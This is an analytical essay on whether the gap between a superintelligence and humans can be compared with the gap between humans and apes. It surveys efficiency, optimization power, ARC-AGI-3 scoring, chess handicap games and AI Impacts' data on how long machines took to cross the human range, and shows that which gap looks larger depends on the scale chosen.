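A game for apes, humans and machines would have to be learnable from rewards, without instructions. Apes would have to win sometimes, perhaps against toddlers or weak programs, and the game would need room for skill far above that of the best humans. Fast reactions and good eyesight shouldn't decide the result, so the players might take turns on a touchscreen.

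Very simple games can't separate the strongest players from much weaker ones. In matching pennies, two players secretly choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match and the other if they differ. Anyone who chooses at random breaks even on average against every opponent, so an ape pressing buttons at random would tie with a superintelligence. Chess has the opposite problem of being too hard for an ape to learn.

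A contest to find and hide food in a simulated arena, like the one in the Animal-AI Environment, might work better. Apes could compete with toddlers, toddlers with older children, and adults with machines, all under the same rules. This would avoid one weakness of linking written tests to animal tests, which is that the content changes from one test to the next. However, adults might play perfectly in a small arena, and apes might search at random in one complex enough to challenge a superintelligence.

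Testers could check such a scale by having players two links apart play each other. If a chimpanzee's odds of beating a toddler are 1 to 3, and the toddler's odds of beating an older child are also 1 to 3, the chimpanzee's odds of beating the older child should be 1 to 9. Results that clearly differed from this would show that the ratings can't support a gap ratio, even if every player were ranked correctly.

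## Measuring a gap by what each side can predict, outdo or concede

With the scales described so far, a tester scores each agent and subtracts one score from the other. A tester can also compare two agents directly, by checking whether one can predict the other's mistakes, find better moves, or give the other a head start and still win. These comparisons need no zero or unit, so the tester can ask the same questions about a human and an ape as about a superintelligence and a human.

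### Errors the observer cannot foresee

Yudkowsky calls an agent efficient relative to an observer in a given domain if it never makes a real error that the observer could systematically predict. The Arbital article *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* divides this into two kinds. An agent is epistemically efficient if the observer can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong. It is instrumentally efficient if its strategy always serves its own goals at least as well as any strategy the observer can think of.

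An efficient agent can still be wrong. A superintelligence couldn't know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but people shouldn't expect to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high. It could follow any reasoning that led them to expect the error, and would already have corrected it. Yudkowsky compares this to the stock market. The stock prices of large companies often turn out to be wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict a 10% change a month ahead, because traders who saw it coming would already have moved the price.

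Chess illustrates the instrumental kind. When Magnus Carlsen makes a move that looks bad to an ordinary player, she should conclude that she has missed something. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that Carlsen is efficient relative to most people but not relative to Stockfish. It adds that usually winning isn't enough for efficiency, because a moderately better player still makes some blunders that the loser correctly recognizes. The Spectator Australia describes a position from a match between two top engines. Stockfish evaluated it as practically won, but Leela Chess Zero had found a hidden resource. Stockfish still won the match, so the stronger of two players need not be efficient relative to the weaker.

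An ordinary chess player can confidently predict that Magnus Carlsen will beat her, but she can't predict his moves. If she could, she could play them herself and would be as strong as he is. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power* uses this to explain that describing something as pursuing a goal helps when an observer can predict the outcome but not the steps. A coin that always lands heads doesn't need to be described this way.

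According to Yudkowsky, an agent that is efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain is almost surely superintelligent. Corporations don't qualify, because people often see their mistakes. For example, a company's share price may rise as soon as it dismisses its chief executive. Efficiency depends on the choice of observer, just as the gap ratio depends on the choice of human. A machine might be efficient relative to every individual but not relative to a team of specialists. One commenter on Arbital objects that little changes at the threshold itself, because a system with a few visible blind spots could be about as valuable, or as dangerous, as one with none.

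### Testing the relation in both directions

Efficiency can be turned into a test. Suppose Ann and Bob answer the same questions using the same information. Each then sees the other's answers and changes any that look wrong, and the tester counts how many of the changes help. (This assumes that helpful and harmful changes are about equally large.)

- If 90% of Ann's changes to Bob's answers help, but only 30% of Bob's changes to hers do, Ann looks efficient relative to Bob on these questions, and Bob is not efficient relative to Ann.
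- If 70% of the changes help in both directions, each sees mistakes that the other misses. A machine with the uneven abilities that Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect might have this relation to humans.
- If no more than half of the changes help in either direction, Ann and Bob may simply be equals. Two copies of the same program would give this result.

The tester can do the same in a game by letting Bob replace one of Ann's moves and playing both versions to the end many times.

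No finite test can prove efficiency. If Bob objects to 300 of Ann's answers and is wrong every time, the tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of such objections would be right. The test also needs a way to determine who was right. Testers can check forecasts against events and judge games by their results, but if a machine's plan is too complicated for people to evaluate, they may not be able to tell whether changing it would help.

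An ape's choices can show what it expects. In *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to virtual competitors?*, Rapport Munro, Allritz and colleagues (2025) gave fifteen chimpanzees experience of two virtual competitors that preferred different targets. The chimpanzees then had to choose which of two targets to approach, depending on which competitor was present. A tester could adapt this design to see whether a chimpanzee learns to exploit a human competitor's regular mistake.

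Humans would presumably foresee far more of an ape's errors than an ape would of theirs. But the comparison is fair only if both have the same information, because a chimpanzee that saw where food was hidden can correct a person who was looking away. There may also be domains where humans have no advantage.

### Chimpanzees in a guessing game

*Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (Martin, Bhui and colleagues, 2014) describes one possible case. Two chimpanzees played versions of matching pennies for food, pressing left or right on touchscreens. The Matcher won if their choices were the same, and the Mismatcher won if they differed. Neither knew the other's payoffs at the start.

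The researchers compared the chimpanzees' choices with the Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If all wins pay the same, both players should press right half the time. If matching on the left instead pays the Matcher 4 units and matching on the right pays 1, the Matcher can expect 4(1 − q) from pressing left and q from pressing right, where q is the probability that the Mismatcher presses right. These are equal when q = 0.8, and at any other value the Matcher could gain by always pressing the same side. So the Mismatcher should now press right 80% of the time, although only the Matcher's payoffs have changed, and the Matcher should still press each side half the time.

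At equilibrium, Mismatchers would press right 50%, 75% and 80% of the time in the three games tested, and the chimpanzees did so 50%, 73% and 79% of the time. Two groups of people, in Japan and in Bossou, Guinea, also played the third game. Across both roles, the chimpanzees' rates differed from the equilibrium by an average of 2 percentage points and the people's by about 13. The chimpanzees were still closer over their first 400 trials, the number that the people had played.

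Such a deviation is an error that an opponent can exploit. If a Mismatcher in the example above pressed right 67% of the time instead of 80%, a Matcher who always pressed left would win an average of 1.32 units per round instead of 0.80.

By this measure the chimpanzees played better, so human superiority isn't uniform. But the same study also found that the chimpanzees' individual choices were easier to predict. A statistical model based on the opponent's earlier choices and the payoffs fitted the chimpanzees much better than the people. An opponent who knew only how often a chimpanzee pressed right could gain little, while one who tracked the sequence might gain more. (This analysis left out a quarter of the chimpanzee sessions, in which a player strongly favoured one side.)

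Chimpanzees and people never played each other, so the study can't show which species would outguess the other. The chimpanzees also played against their mothers or offspring and had used touchscreens in earlier experiments. Martin and colleagues don't think such differences fully explain the result. They tentatively suggest that chimpanzees have kept a skill at tracking opponents that humans partly lost as language developed.

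### Optimization power in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky also proposes a way to measure how well an agent gets what it wants. One lists the possible outcomes, ranks them by the agent's own preferences, and finds the fraction that are at least as good as what the agent achieved. Its optimization power is

bits = log₂(1 / fraction at least as good)

An agent that reaches an outcome in the best 1 in 1,024 has exerted 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. For example, a row of ten coins has 1,024 possible arrangements. If an agent wants as many heads as possible and gets all ten, it has exerted 10 bits. If it gets nine heads, 11 of the 1,024 arrangements are at least as good, so it has exerted log₂(1,024/11), or about 6.5 bits.

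The preference order has to be the agent's own. An agent that wanted tails and got ten heads would score zero, because every arrangement is at least as good as that one. An observer who doesn't know what an agent wants has to infer it from behaviour, and can make any result look impressive by deciding afterwards that the agent wanted it. Yudkowsky guards against this by requiring that assuming a mind with certain goals improve predictions by more than it adds in complexity.

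The number of bits also depends on how one counts the outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such proposals, assumes a default probability distribution, which can represent what would happen if the agent didn't act. Suppose an ape gets seven heads, a human nine and a superintelligence ten. The table uses three defaults.

| Default | Ape | Human | Superintelligence | Human–ape gap | Superintelligence–human gap | Gap ratio |
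| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every arrangement of the coins is equally likely | 2.54 | 6.54 | 10.00 | 4.00 | 3.46 | 0.86 |
| Every number of heads from 0 to 10 is equally likely | 1.46 | 2.46 | 3.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Each coin lands heads three-quarters of the time | 0.37 | 2.03 | 4.15 | 1.67 | 2.12 | 1.27 |

The choice of default therefore decides which gap is larger. The first default seems natural for the coins, but when the task is discovering a drug or winning an argument, nobody knows how likely each outcome would be without the agent. *Draft introduction to optimization* points out that if outcomes vary continuously, reaching exactly the best one can count as infinitely many bits.

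The last row of the table resembles a mistake that Yudkowsky thinks people make. When a solution is obvious to them, they assume it was likely to come up anyway and credit it with few bits, although a chimpanzee might find it very hard. They start counting near their own level instead of from random behaviour, which makes the gap between humans and apes look smaller.

Bits alone also don't measure effort. A program that tries random arrangements of the coins until it gets ten heads needs 1,024 attempts on average and still scores 10 bits. Early comments on *Measuring Optimization Power* included this complaint and a question about how the measure differs from wealth or power. Yudkowsky answers by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Intelligence Explosion's *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”* expresses this as optimization power divided by the resources used. A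 gift of ten billion dollars would help someone reach many goals but would not make that person more intelligent.

Dividing by resources means choosing which resource to count. An agent that exerts 10 bits in five hours averages 2 bits per hour, and one that exerts 6 bits in two hours averages 3. The second is more efficient in time, but might be less efficient in energy or money.

### Learning from less experience

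François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, counts the information a learner needs. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how well a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes

value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows about the solution at the start. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty, from 0 to 1, measures how much the solution needed later goes beyond both the simplest one that worked in training and what the system knew at the start. All three are fractions of the information in the shortest solution, measured by Kolmogorov complexity. The value is how much the tester cares about the task.

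Suppose two learners reach the same skill on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.2. The quick learner needs 0.3 of experience, and the slow one needs 1.0 because it has to see the same information repeatedly. Leaving out skill and value, which are the same for both, the quick learner scores 0.6/(0.2 + 0.3), or 1.2, and the slow one scores 0.6/(0.2 + 1.0), or 0.5. A program with most of the solution built in would score low, however well it performed.

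Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because they depend on Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet accepts that the result also depends on the tasks and values the tester chooses. He rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure every intelligence on one absolute scale, and thinks that for now the only meaningful scope for a test is tasks relevant to humans. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) agrees that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word.

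Chollet wants tests to assume only knowledge that humans are born with, such as that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. He notes that other primates share most of this knowledge, so such a test might work for apes too. But he says that an AI system with more extensive prior knowledge shouldn't take it. This rule would exclude any machine trained on a large part of human writing, including most of the likely candidates for superintelligence.

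### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 uses a much simpler measure of efficiency, the number of actions a player needs to complete each level of an unfamiliar game. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes the test, ten members of the public try each game. The human baseline for a level, h, is roughly the median number of actions among those who complete it. A machine that completes the level in a actions scores

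(h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If people need 10 actions and the machine needs 100, it scores 1%. Squaring penalises inefficiency more heavily, since a machine that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25% instead of 50%. Later levels count for more, and a game's total can't exceed 100%. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* also squares the cap, but *VISTA* (2026), which uses the official scoring program, gives the version above.)

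The test measures how far a machine falls short of people, but hardly measures how far it exceeds them. If people need 100 actions, a machine that needs 93 gets the maximum score for the level, and so does one that needs 50. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is therefore little more than a lower limit on its ability. The testers also stop a run at five times the human count, where its score would be only 4%. An ape that needed six times as many actions as a person would therefore score zero, the same as one that would never finish.

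Removing these limits would help, but the tester would still have to choose between subtracting action counts and dividing them, as with the time taken per puzzle. Every level also has a minimum number of actions. If that minimum were 40, no machine could be more than 2.5 times as efficient as people who need 100. Thinking time between actions isn't counted, so a machine can think for an hour before each move without lowering its score.

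### Handicaps that make a game even

A handicap measures how much the stronger player can give up before the contest becomes even. In chess, giving knight odds means starting without one knight. The developers of Leela Chess Zero have trained versions of their engine to play with such handicaps. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) and *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) include knight-odds games against the grandmasters Aleksandr Lenderman and Liang. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* gives the results of Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, and Blass's *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) quotes Benjamin's score with one game left. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports the result for queen-for-knight odds, where Leela gives up its queen and the opponent gives up a knight.

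| Opponent | Leela's handicap | Speed | Leela's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenderman | Knight | 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Liang | Knight | Mixed | 6 wins, 7 draws, 1 loss |
| Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Nakamura | Rook | Blitz | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Benjamin | Knight | Classical | Behind 3–4 with one game left |
| Jeffery Xiong | Queen for knight | Blitz | Lost 14–20 |

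Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps to run these versions of Leela, estimates in *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) that at classical speed, rook odds should give an even match with a player rated about 2,400, and knight odds with one rated about 2,600. But in blitz, Leela at rook odds performed at about 2,900 against players in the world's top 50. So the value of the extra rook depends heavily on how long the human has to think. Liang's results show this too. He won none of his ten games at three minutes plus two seconds a move, but won one and drew three of the other four.

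The pieces also don't provide a fixed unit. Kaufman estimates that starting without a knight is a handicap of about 3 pawns, without a rook about 4, and without a queen about 8. He considers the traditional values of 3, 5 and 9 to be endgame values that don't apply to the starting position. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) ranks handicaps from one knight to a queen and two rooks, but the ranking doesn't measure the gaps between them.

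The size of the handicap also depends on how well the stronger player can predict the weaker one's mistakes. According to an article on Lichess, Leela avoids exchanging pieces in these games, even when this worsens its position, and steers towards positions that people have little experience of. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* explains that its training used a model of how people in general play. An equally weak opponent with different habits might need a smaller handicap. The same post suggests that records of casual games may overstate Leela's strength, because people who start winning tend to stop or switch to a harder handicap, while losers keep trying.

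### Comparing two one-sided contests

Handicaps can compare the two gaps only if both pairs play the same game. In chess, an ape moving at random would probably lose even to the chess engine Leela playing without its queen and rooks. In a search for hidden food, a human could give a chimpanzee a head start, and a machine could give one to the human. If the first contest becomes even at 30 seconds and the second at 20, a contest between the machine and the chimpanzee should become even at 50. That result would support adding the handicaps, though only for that game. But 30 seconds is a large head start if the search takes a minute and a small one if it takes an hour, so the tester might reasonably compare percentages instead.

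Foreseeing errors doesn't depend on a particular game, so a tester can check it in many domains for both pairs (ape and human, human and superintelligence). But it can't show which gap is larger if dominance is complete in both. Suppose humans can foresee all of an ape's errors and the ape can foresee none of theirs, and the same is true of a superintelligence and humans. The test would then give the same result for both pairs, whether the ratio of the gaps on some other scale was 0.1 or 100.

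When dominance is incomplete, the results can differ. Humans might be efficient relative to chimpanzees in 17 of 20 domains, and a machine efficient relative to humans in all 20. The machine's lead would cover more domains but would not necessarily be larger, since it might be just big enough for efficiency in each domain while the human lead was enormous in 17.

A tester could measure the size of a gap by counting intermediate agents. This would mean finding the longest chain from ape to human, and from human to machine, in which each agent is efficient relative to the one before. The first chain might include young children, and the second might include older AI systems. The count would depend on which agents were available and how long each observer had to look for errors. It would also treat every link as an equal step, as Fechner did with sensations.

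## Comparing the superintelligence–human gap with the human–ape gap

A framework can show which gap is larger only if it gives an ape, a human and a superintelligence each a value on its scale. The sizes of the differences between those values must also be comparable, and any maximum score must be high enough to capture the superintelligence's full lead. The answer should stay the same under other choices of unit, weights or reference machine that are about as defensible.

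The table applies these requirements to each framework. The decimals in the last column are gap ratios from earlier sections. For C-test ONE, the Epoch Capabilities Index and time horizons, three AI models stand in for the three subjects. In chess, a player who moves at random stands in for the ape. The other ratios come from invented cases.

| Framework | Do all three have a value? | Is the order of differences fixed? | Is there a ceiling? | Can another choice reverse the answer? |
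| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IQ | No, only humans and machines that can read | No, scores are ranks | Highest rank in the sample | Yes, any rescaling that keeps the ranks |
| Additive conjoint measurement | If all three take the same tasks | If the axioms hold | Only if a subject passes every task | Yes: 1, or 2.7 in multiplicative form |
| Legg–Hutter measure | In theory, but nobody can calculate them | For one reference machine | AIXI's score | Yes: 0.19, or 1.63 on another machine |
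| C-test ONE | Only machines so far | In bits, at one success rate | Hardest item, 380 bits | Yes: 0.94, or 1.26 on another machine |
| Primate Cognition Test Battery | Only apes, monkeys, birds and small children | No, scores are percentages | Adults would pass most tasks | Yes, children lead apes in one domain only |
| Weighted average of abilities | If all three take the same tests | If each ability has an interval scale | Depends on the tests | Yes: 0.2 to 3, depending on weights |
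| Epoch Capabilities Index | Machines, and people in one variant | By convention | Where benchmarks saturate | Yes: 0.85, or 6.8 after rescaling |
| ADeLe levels | Machines and people | In factors of ten | About 9.9, the best person alive | Yes: 1, or 2.2 with measured bases |
| Time horizons | Machines, and people given a time limit | In minutes or doublings | Longest task with a human time | Yes: 3.1 in minutes, 0.36 in doublings |
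| Elo ratings in chess | With the random mover | If log-odds add up | Draws limit the lead | Yes: 2.6 from the median player, 0.27 from Carlsen |
| Efficiency relative to an observer | No, it is a relation between two agents | No | Complete dominance | It gives no answer to reverse |
| Optimization power | If testers know what each subject wants | For one set of default probabilities | Best possible outcome | Yes: 0.86, or 1.27 with another default |
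| ARC-AGI-3 action counts | Machines and people | In actions or in factors | 1.15 on each level | Yes, by subtracting or dividing |
| Handicaps | In a game all three can play | If handicaps add up | Largest possible handicap | Yes, by using seconds or percentages |

None of the frameworks meets every requirement, but some failures are easier to fix than others. Researchers could supply missing values by testing more kinds of subject and raise many of the ceilings by writing harder tasks. More data would not remove most of the reversals in the last column, because the competing versions of a scale usually describe the same results equally well. To get an answer, researchers have to argue that one version suits the purpose better.

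One gap can still be large enough to exceed another on all the usual scales. Suppose three subjects have time horizons of 1, 2 and 1,000 minutes. The upper gap is larger both in minutes (998 against 1) and in doublings (about 9 against 1). A tester can therefore compare the gaps on each scale that people seriously defend, and report whether the same one is larger on all of them. Published arguments about the superintelligence–human and human–ape gaps can be checked in the same way.

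### Distance between brain designs

In his essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky argues that the human range is narrow because Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Chimpanzees and mice have these too, so the list alone doesn't show that those animals are far from humans on the scale. Counting genetic differences would support him better, since two people are much more alike genetically than a person and a chimpanzee. His conclusion about humans and chimpanzees would therefore probably still hold in different units, as long as the scale still measures design.

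A scale based on how much a design differs from the human brain is no use for measuring the gap between humans and a superintelligence. A pocket calculator differs from a human brain in design far more than a chimpanzee's brain does, so a machine could be very far from humans on this scale and still have hardly any intelligence.

Yudkowsky adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell Einstein from the village idiot. He is thus measuring the distance between two minds by how well a chimpanzee can tell them apart. But a chimpanzee presumably couldn't tell Einstein from a superintelligence either, so by this standard the gap between those two would also be tiny.

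To show how much room there is above Einstein, he switches to comparing how many insights each mind produces. If an important insight takes five minutes, a machine that spent 16 hours a day this way could have 5,760 in a 30-day month. Suppose a good physicist has one a month and an ape has none. The machine then has 5,759 more insights than the physicist, who has one more than the ape. As ratios, the machine has 5,760 times as many as the physicist, while the physicist's ratio to the ape is infinite. The gap between machine and physicist is therefore the larger one if measured by subtraction, but the smaller one if measured by division.

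Bostrom also writes that a dumb person and a clever one have "nearly indistinguishable minds", in a passage that Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes* reproduces. His predictions, however, concern how fast machines will improve. *Superintelligence 6*, a post for the reading group on his book, summarises his model:

rate of change in intelligence = effort / recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make a system more intelligent. Whether it rises or falls depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose steady effort raises a machine's score from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 over three years, so recalcitrance is constant. If we replace each score x with 2ˣ, the scores become 2, 4, 8 and 16. The same effort now produces a gain twice as large as the previous year's, so recalcitrance halves every year.

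The machine passes a particular human on the same date on both scales. Bostrom's main prediction is also about timing. He classes the transition from human-level AI to a radical superintelligence as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) or slow (decades or centuries), and thinks a fast or moderate transition likely. This prediction makes sense without a unit of intelligence, as long as something else defines the end point, such as being able to do everything human civilization can do.

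Counting generations of self-improving machines doesn't measure distance either. Chalmers considers a case where a 10% increase in intelligence leads to only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine is more intelligent than the one that built it, but even an endless series would never exceed the starting level of intelligence by more than about 21%.

### Distance in performance

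*The range of human intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, distinguishes performance (how well a mind does the tasks people care about) from development effort (how hard it is to build a machine that performs at that level). It concludes that the range of human performance is large compared with the range below it, but doesn't estimate the size of the range above.

AI Impacts suggests, partly from differences in people's performance, that the range from mediocre ability to genius is many times larger than the range below mediocre ability. In 1957, William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive ones. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100.

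This conclusion depends on measuring the gaps by subtraction. Suppose a mediocre researcher produces 1 paper, the best produces 10 and an ape produces none. The best researcher is then 9 papers ahead of the mediocre one, who is only 1 ahead of the ape. If the gaps are measured by division instead, the best researcher is ahead of the mediocre one by a factor of 10, but the gap between the mediocre researcher and the ape is infinite. A tenfold difference in output may also come from small differences in ability. If research requires four skills whose effects multiply, someone who is 1.8 times as good at each will produce about 10.5 times as much.

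AI Impacts also explains why Yudkowsky could be right about design even if human performance varies widely. New harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection takes time to remove them, so people with nearly identical brains can still perform very differently. Similarly, breaking a random part often makes a machine much worse, even if the machine was hard to design. The two sides mainly disagree about development effort, and human variation alone provides little evidence about that.

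Slate Star Codex also considers brain volume, which ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in a sample of 46 men and is about 275 to 500 in chimpanzees. The blogger suggests, very tentatively, that Einstein may be as far above the village idiot as the idiot is above a chimpanzee. The largest human brain in the sample is 450 cubic centimetres bigger than the smallest, which is at least 550 bigger than a chimpanzee's, and this roughly supports him. The support is weaker if the volumes are compared as ratios, because the largest human brain is 1.4 times the size of the smallest, which is at least 2.1 times the size of a chimpanzee's. Neither comparison includes a superintelligence, which may not have a brain.

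He also compares human intelligence to the size of whales, writing that a bacterium and an elephant differ by less than two subspecies of blue whale do. He is comparing differences in tonnes. The elephant is more than a billion billion times as heavy as the bacterium, while the whales' weights differ by a factor of about two. Even for weight, where everyone accepts the unit, which gap is larger depends on whether one subtracts or divides.

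According to a 2023 online argument, which led to the discussion of chess ratings, the median practitioner in many fields, including mathematics, programming and music, is closer to a complete beginner than to the best in the world. Another of its claims is that an ordinary person, like a chimpanzee, could contribute nothing useful to inventing general relativity. The argument implicitly measures ability by success at tasks that only the best people can do. As one respondent pointed out, such tasks would put everyone else at the bottom however narrow the range of ability was. Tasks that nearly all adults can do, such as giving a stranger directions, would put the adults together and the chimpanzee far below them.

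Another reply mentions a 1960s experiment on learning to pick the odd one out of a set of objects. Chimpanzees needed 1,310 trials, children aged four to six needed 760, and the best human group needed 138. The human range is wider than the gap between chimpanzees and children both by subtraction (622 trials against 550) and by division (a factor of 5.5 against 1.7). The claim of a wide human range therefore holds on both scales here, but this is a single experiment, and the low end of its human range is small children.

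### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts has tried to find out how long machines took to go from beginner to the level of the best humans. Its figures cover a few tasks, and the starting and final levels differ from task to task.

| Task | Starting level | Final level | Period | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Beginner | Above the best human | 1957–2006 | About 49 |
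| Go | Beginner | Best human | Before 1987–2017 | More than 30 |
| English draughts | Beginner | Close to the best human | About 1956–1994 | About 38 |
| StarCraft | Beginner | Strong professional | 1998–2018 | About 21 |
| Classifying images (ImageNet) | Untrained person | Trained person | 2012–2015 | 3 |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | Just below expert | Expert | 1996–2016 | 10 or 20 |

The dates vary in reliability. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts with a program that the roboticist Hans Moravec rated at about 800 Elo, apparently without a source. It ends with Rybka, which was rated 2,902 when the best human was rated 2,851. As Grace (2020) explains in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, early Go programs mostly didn't play in tournaments, so their strength is partly a guess. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross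 the human range in English draughts* calls its data somewhat unreliable. It ends with a match in which the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion before he withdrew because of illness.

The StarCraft figure doesn't extend to the best human player. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, uses DeepMind's 5–0 win over a professional who finished about 13th in that year's championship circuit, and notes that the comparison depends on how fast the program may give commands. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019) reports that a later version could beat 99.8% of players.

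For eye disease, Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* gives about ten years, although the dates on the page are twenty years apart. The starting level is also debatable, because the 1996 program caught more cases than the average specialist (88% compared with 82%) but correctly cleared fewer healthy patients (84% compared with 95%).

One advantage of measuring the gap in elapsed time is that rescaling a score doesn't change the date on which a machine passes a given level. *Performance trends in AI* (2017) first described progress in image recognition as slowing, then corrected this to roughly steady on the logarithm of the error rate, apart from a jump in 2012. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), the best error rate was 28.2% in 2010, 15.3% in 2012 and 4.5% in 2015. The second improvement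 was 0.84 times the first in percentage points, but twice the first on a logarithmic scale. On either scale, the best program passed the median of five untrained people in 2012 and the better of two trained people in 2015.

AI's slow progress through the range of human skill is therefore evidence, at least for board games, against the idea that AI will pass from the village idiot to Einstein very quickly. It is weaker evidence about AI in general, because the tasks are a biased sample. A commenter on Slate Star Codex suggests that people organise contests between humans and computers only where both have a chance, which would explain why nobody holds one in compiling spreadsheets. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an attempt to extend the work to other skills, found that testers had compared some programs only with experts, so nobody knows when those programs overtook beginners.

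A machine may also take a long time to cross the human range because its abilities are uneven. The same blogger thought in 2017 that self-driving cars were already better than people at reacting quickly and judging distances, but worse at handling ice or animals on the road. The average of such a car's abilities can stay within the human range for years, even though most of the individual skills are outside it.

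Years are not units of ability either, because the effort and equipment behind each year's progress vary. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* lists each year's top program on the computers of its time. The top program in 1984 ran on a 4 MHz processor, and the one that passed human level in 2005 ran at 1,200 MHz. Better programming and faster computers both contributed, but the dates don't show how much each did. Extra money may matter less than one would expect. *Superintelligence 6* finds surprisingly little relationship between funding for renewable energy since the 1970s and several indicators of technical progress.

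In chess, the years programs took to improve and the rating points they gained happen to agree fairly well as measures of a gap above the beginner's level. By AI Impacts' figures, programs gained about 43 Elo points a year up to 2006 and 47 a year from then until 2020, when the best was rated 3,558. Below the beginner's level, the two measures don't agree at all. The first complete chess program may already have played like a human beginner. If so, programs took roughly zero years to cross the gap between an ape's random moves and a beginner's play. But the programmers had given it the rules, which an ape could not learn.

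The upper gap in years also keeps growing as long as programs improve. In chess it had reached 14 years by 2020, about 0.29 times the 49 years from beginner to best human. In draughts, programs reached perfect play in 2007, 13 years after Chinook's match. After that, they could improve only by beating weaker opponents more reliably.

### What can be compared instead

Testers can rank an ape, a human and a machine without a unit of intelligence. If all three have taken the same tests, testers can also compare them ability by ability. A subject that leads in every ability leads however the abilities are weighted, but this result depends on which abilities are listed. If memory is a single entry, humans may lead chimpanzees on it, but chimpanzees might lead on a separate entry for remembering briefly shown numerals. Testers should therefore choose the list before they see the results, and name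 the abilities in which the leader trails as well as counting them.

Researchers can report outcomes in units that matter in practice, such as days, money or lives. In the odd-one-out experiment, chimpanzees needed 1,310 trials and the best people 138. Suppose a machine needed only one. The gap between the machine and the best people would then be about 0.12 times the gap between those people and the chimpanzees when measured in trials, but 2.2 times as large on a logarithmic scale. The three trial counts are more useful than either ratio because a reader can tell from them how much practice each subject would need.

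The purpose of a comparison often determines the unit of measurement. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asks whether a more powerful computer is twice as smart because it calculates square roots twice as fast, or smarter by a constant amount because it predicts the weather a few days further ahead. A farmer deciding when to harvest can use the number of days without converting it into an amount of intelligence.

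The usual objection is that outcomes depend on tools, numbers and culture as well as intelligence. Yudkowsky puts the age of our species at about a hundred thousand years, and for most of that time people had no writing, cities or engines. Humans can do far more now, although their brains have probably changed little. Even Einstein started from the physics of his time. Chess players now learn from chess engines, and AI Impacts suspects that this has raised the highest human rating. Machines could have a similar advantage in numbers, since a company can buy more computers and run more copies.

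The human–ape gap in outcomes will always partly reflect what people have inherited from others. Giving every subject the same tools would remove some of this effect, but an ape can't use most human tools, and no one can ethically raise a child without language or culture to see what a human mind can do alone.

Many people who ask about the gap want to include the advantages humans get from culture and tools. Chalmers writes that we care about an intelligence explosion because of specific capacities, such as doing science, creating weapons or taking over the world, and that we can't assume intelligence is correlated with all of them. Gorillas depend on humans because of what humans can do by working together and using tools, and they would be no better off if most of the human advantage were cultural.

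For the same reason, someone worried that humans will end up like the gorillas should compare human civilization as a whole with the machines and all the copies and equipment they would have. A machine that outperformed any one person might still be weaker than eight billion people with their institutions and computers.
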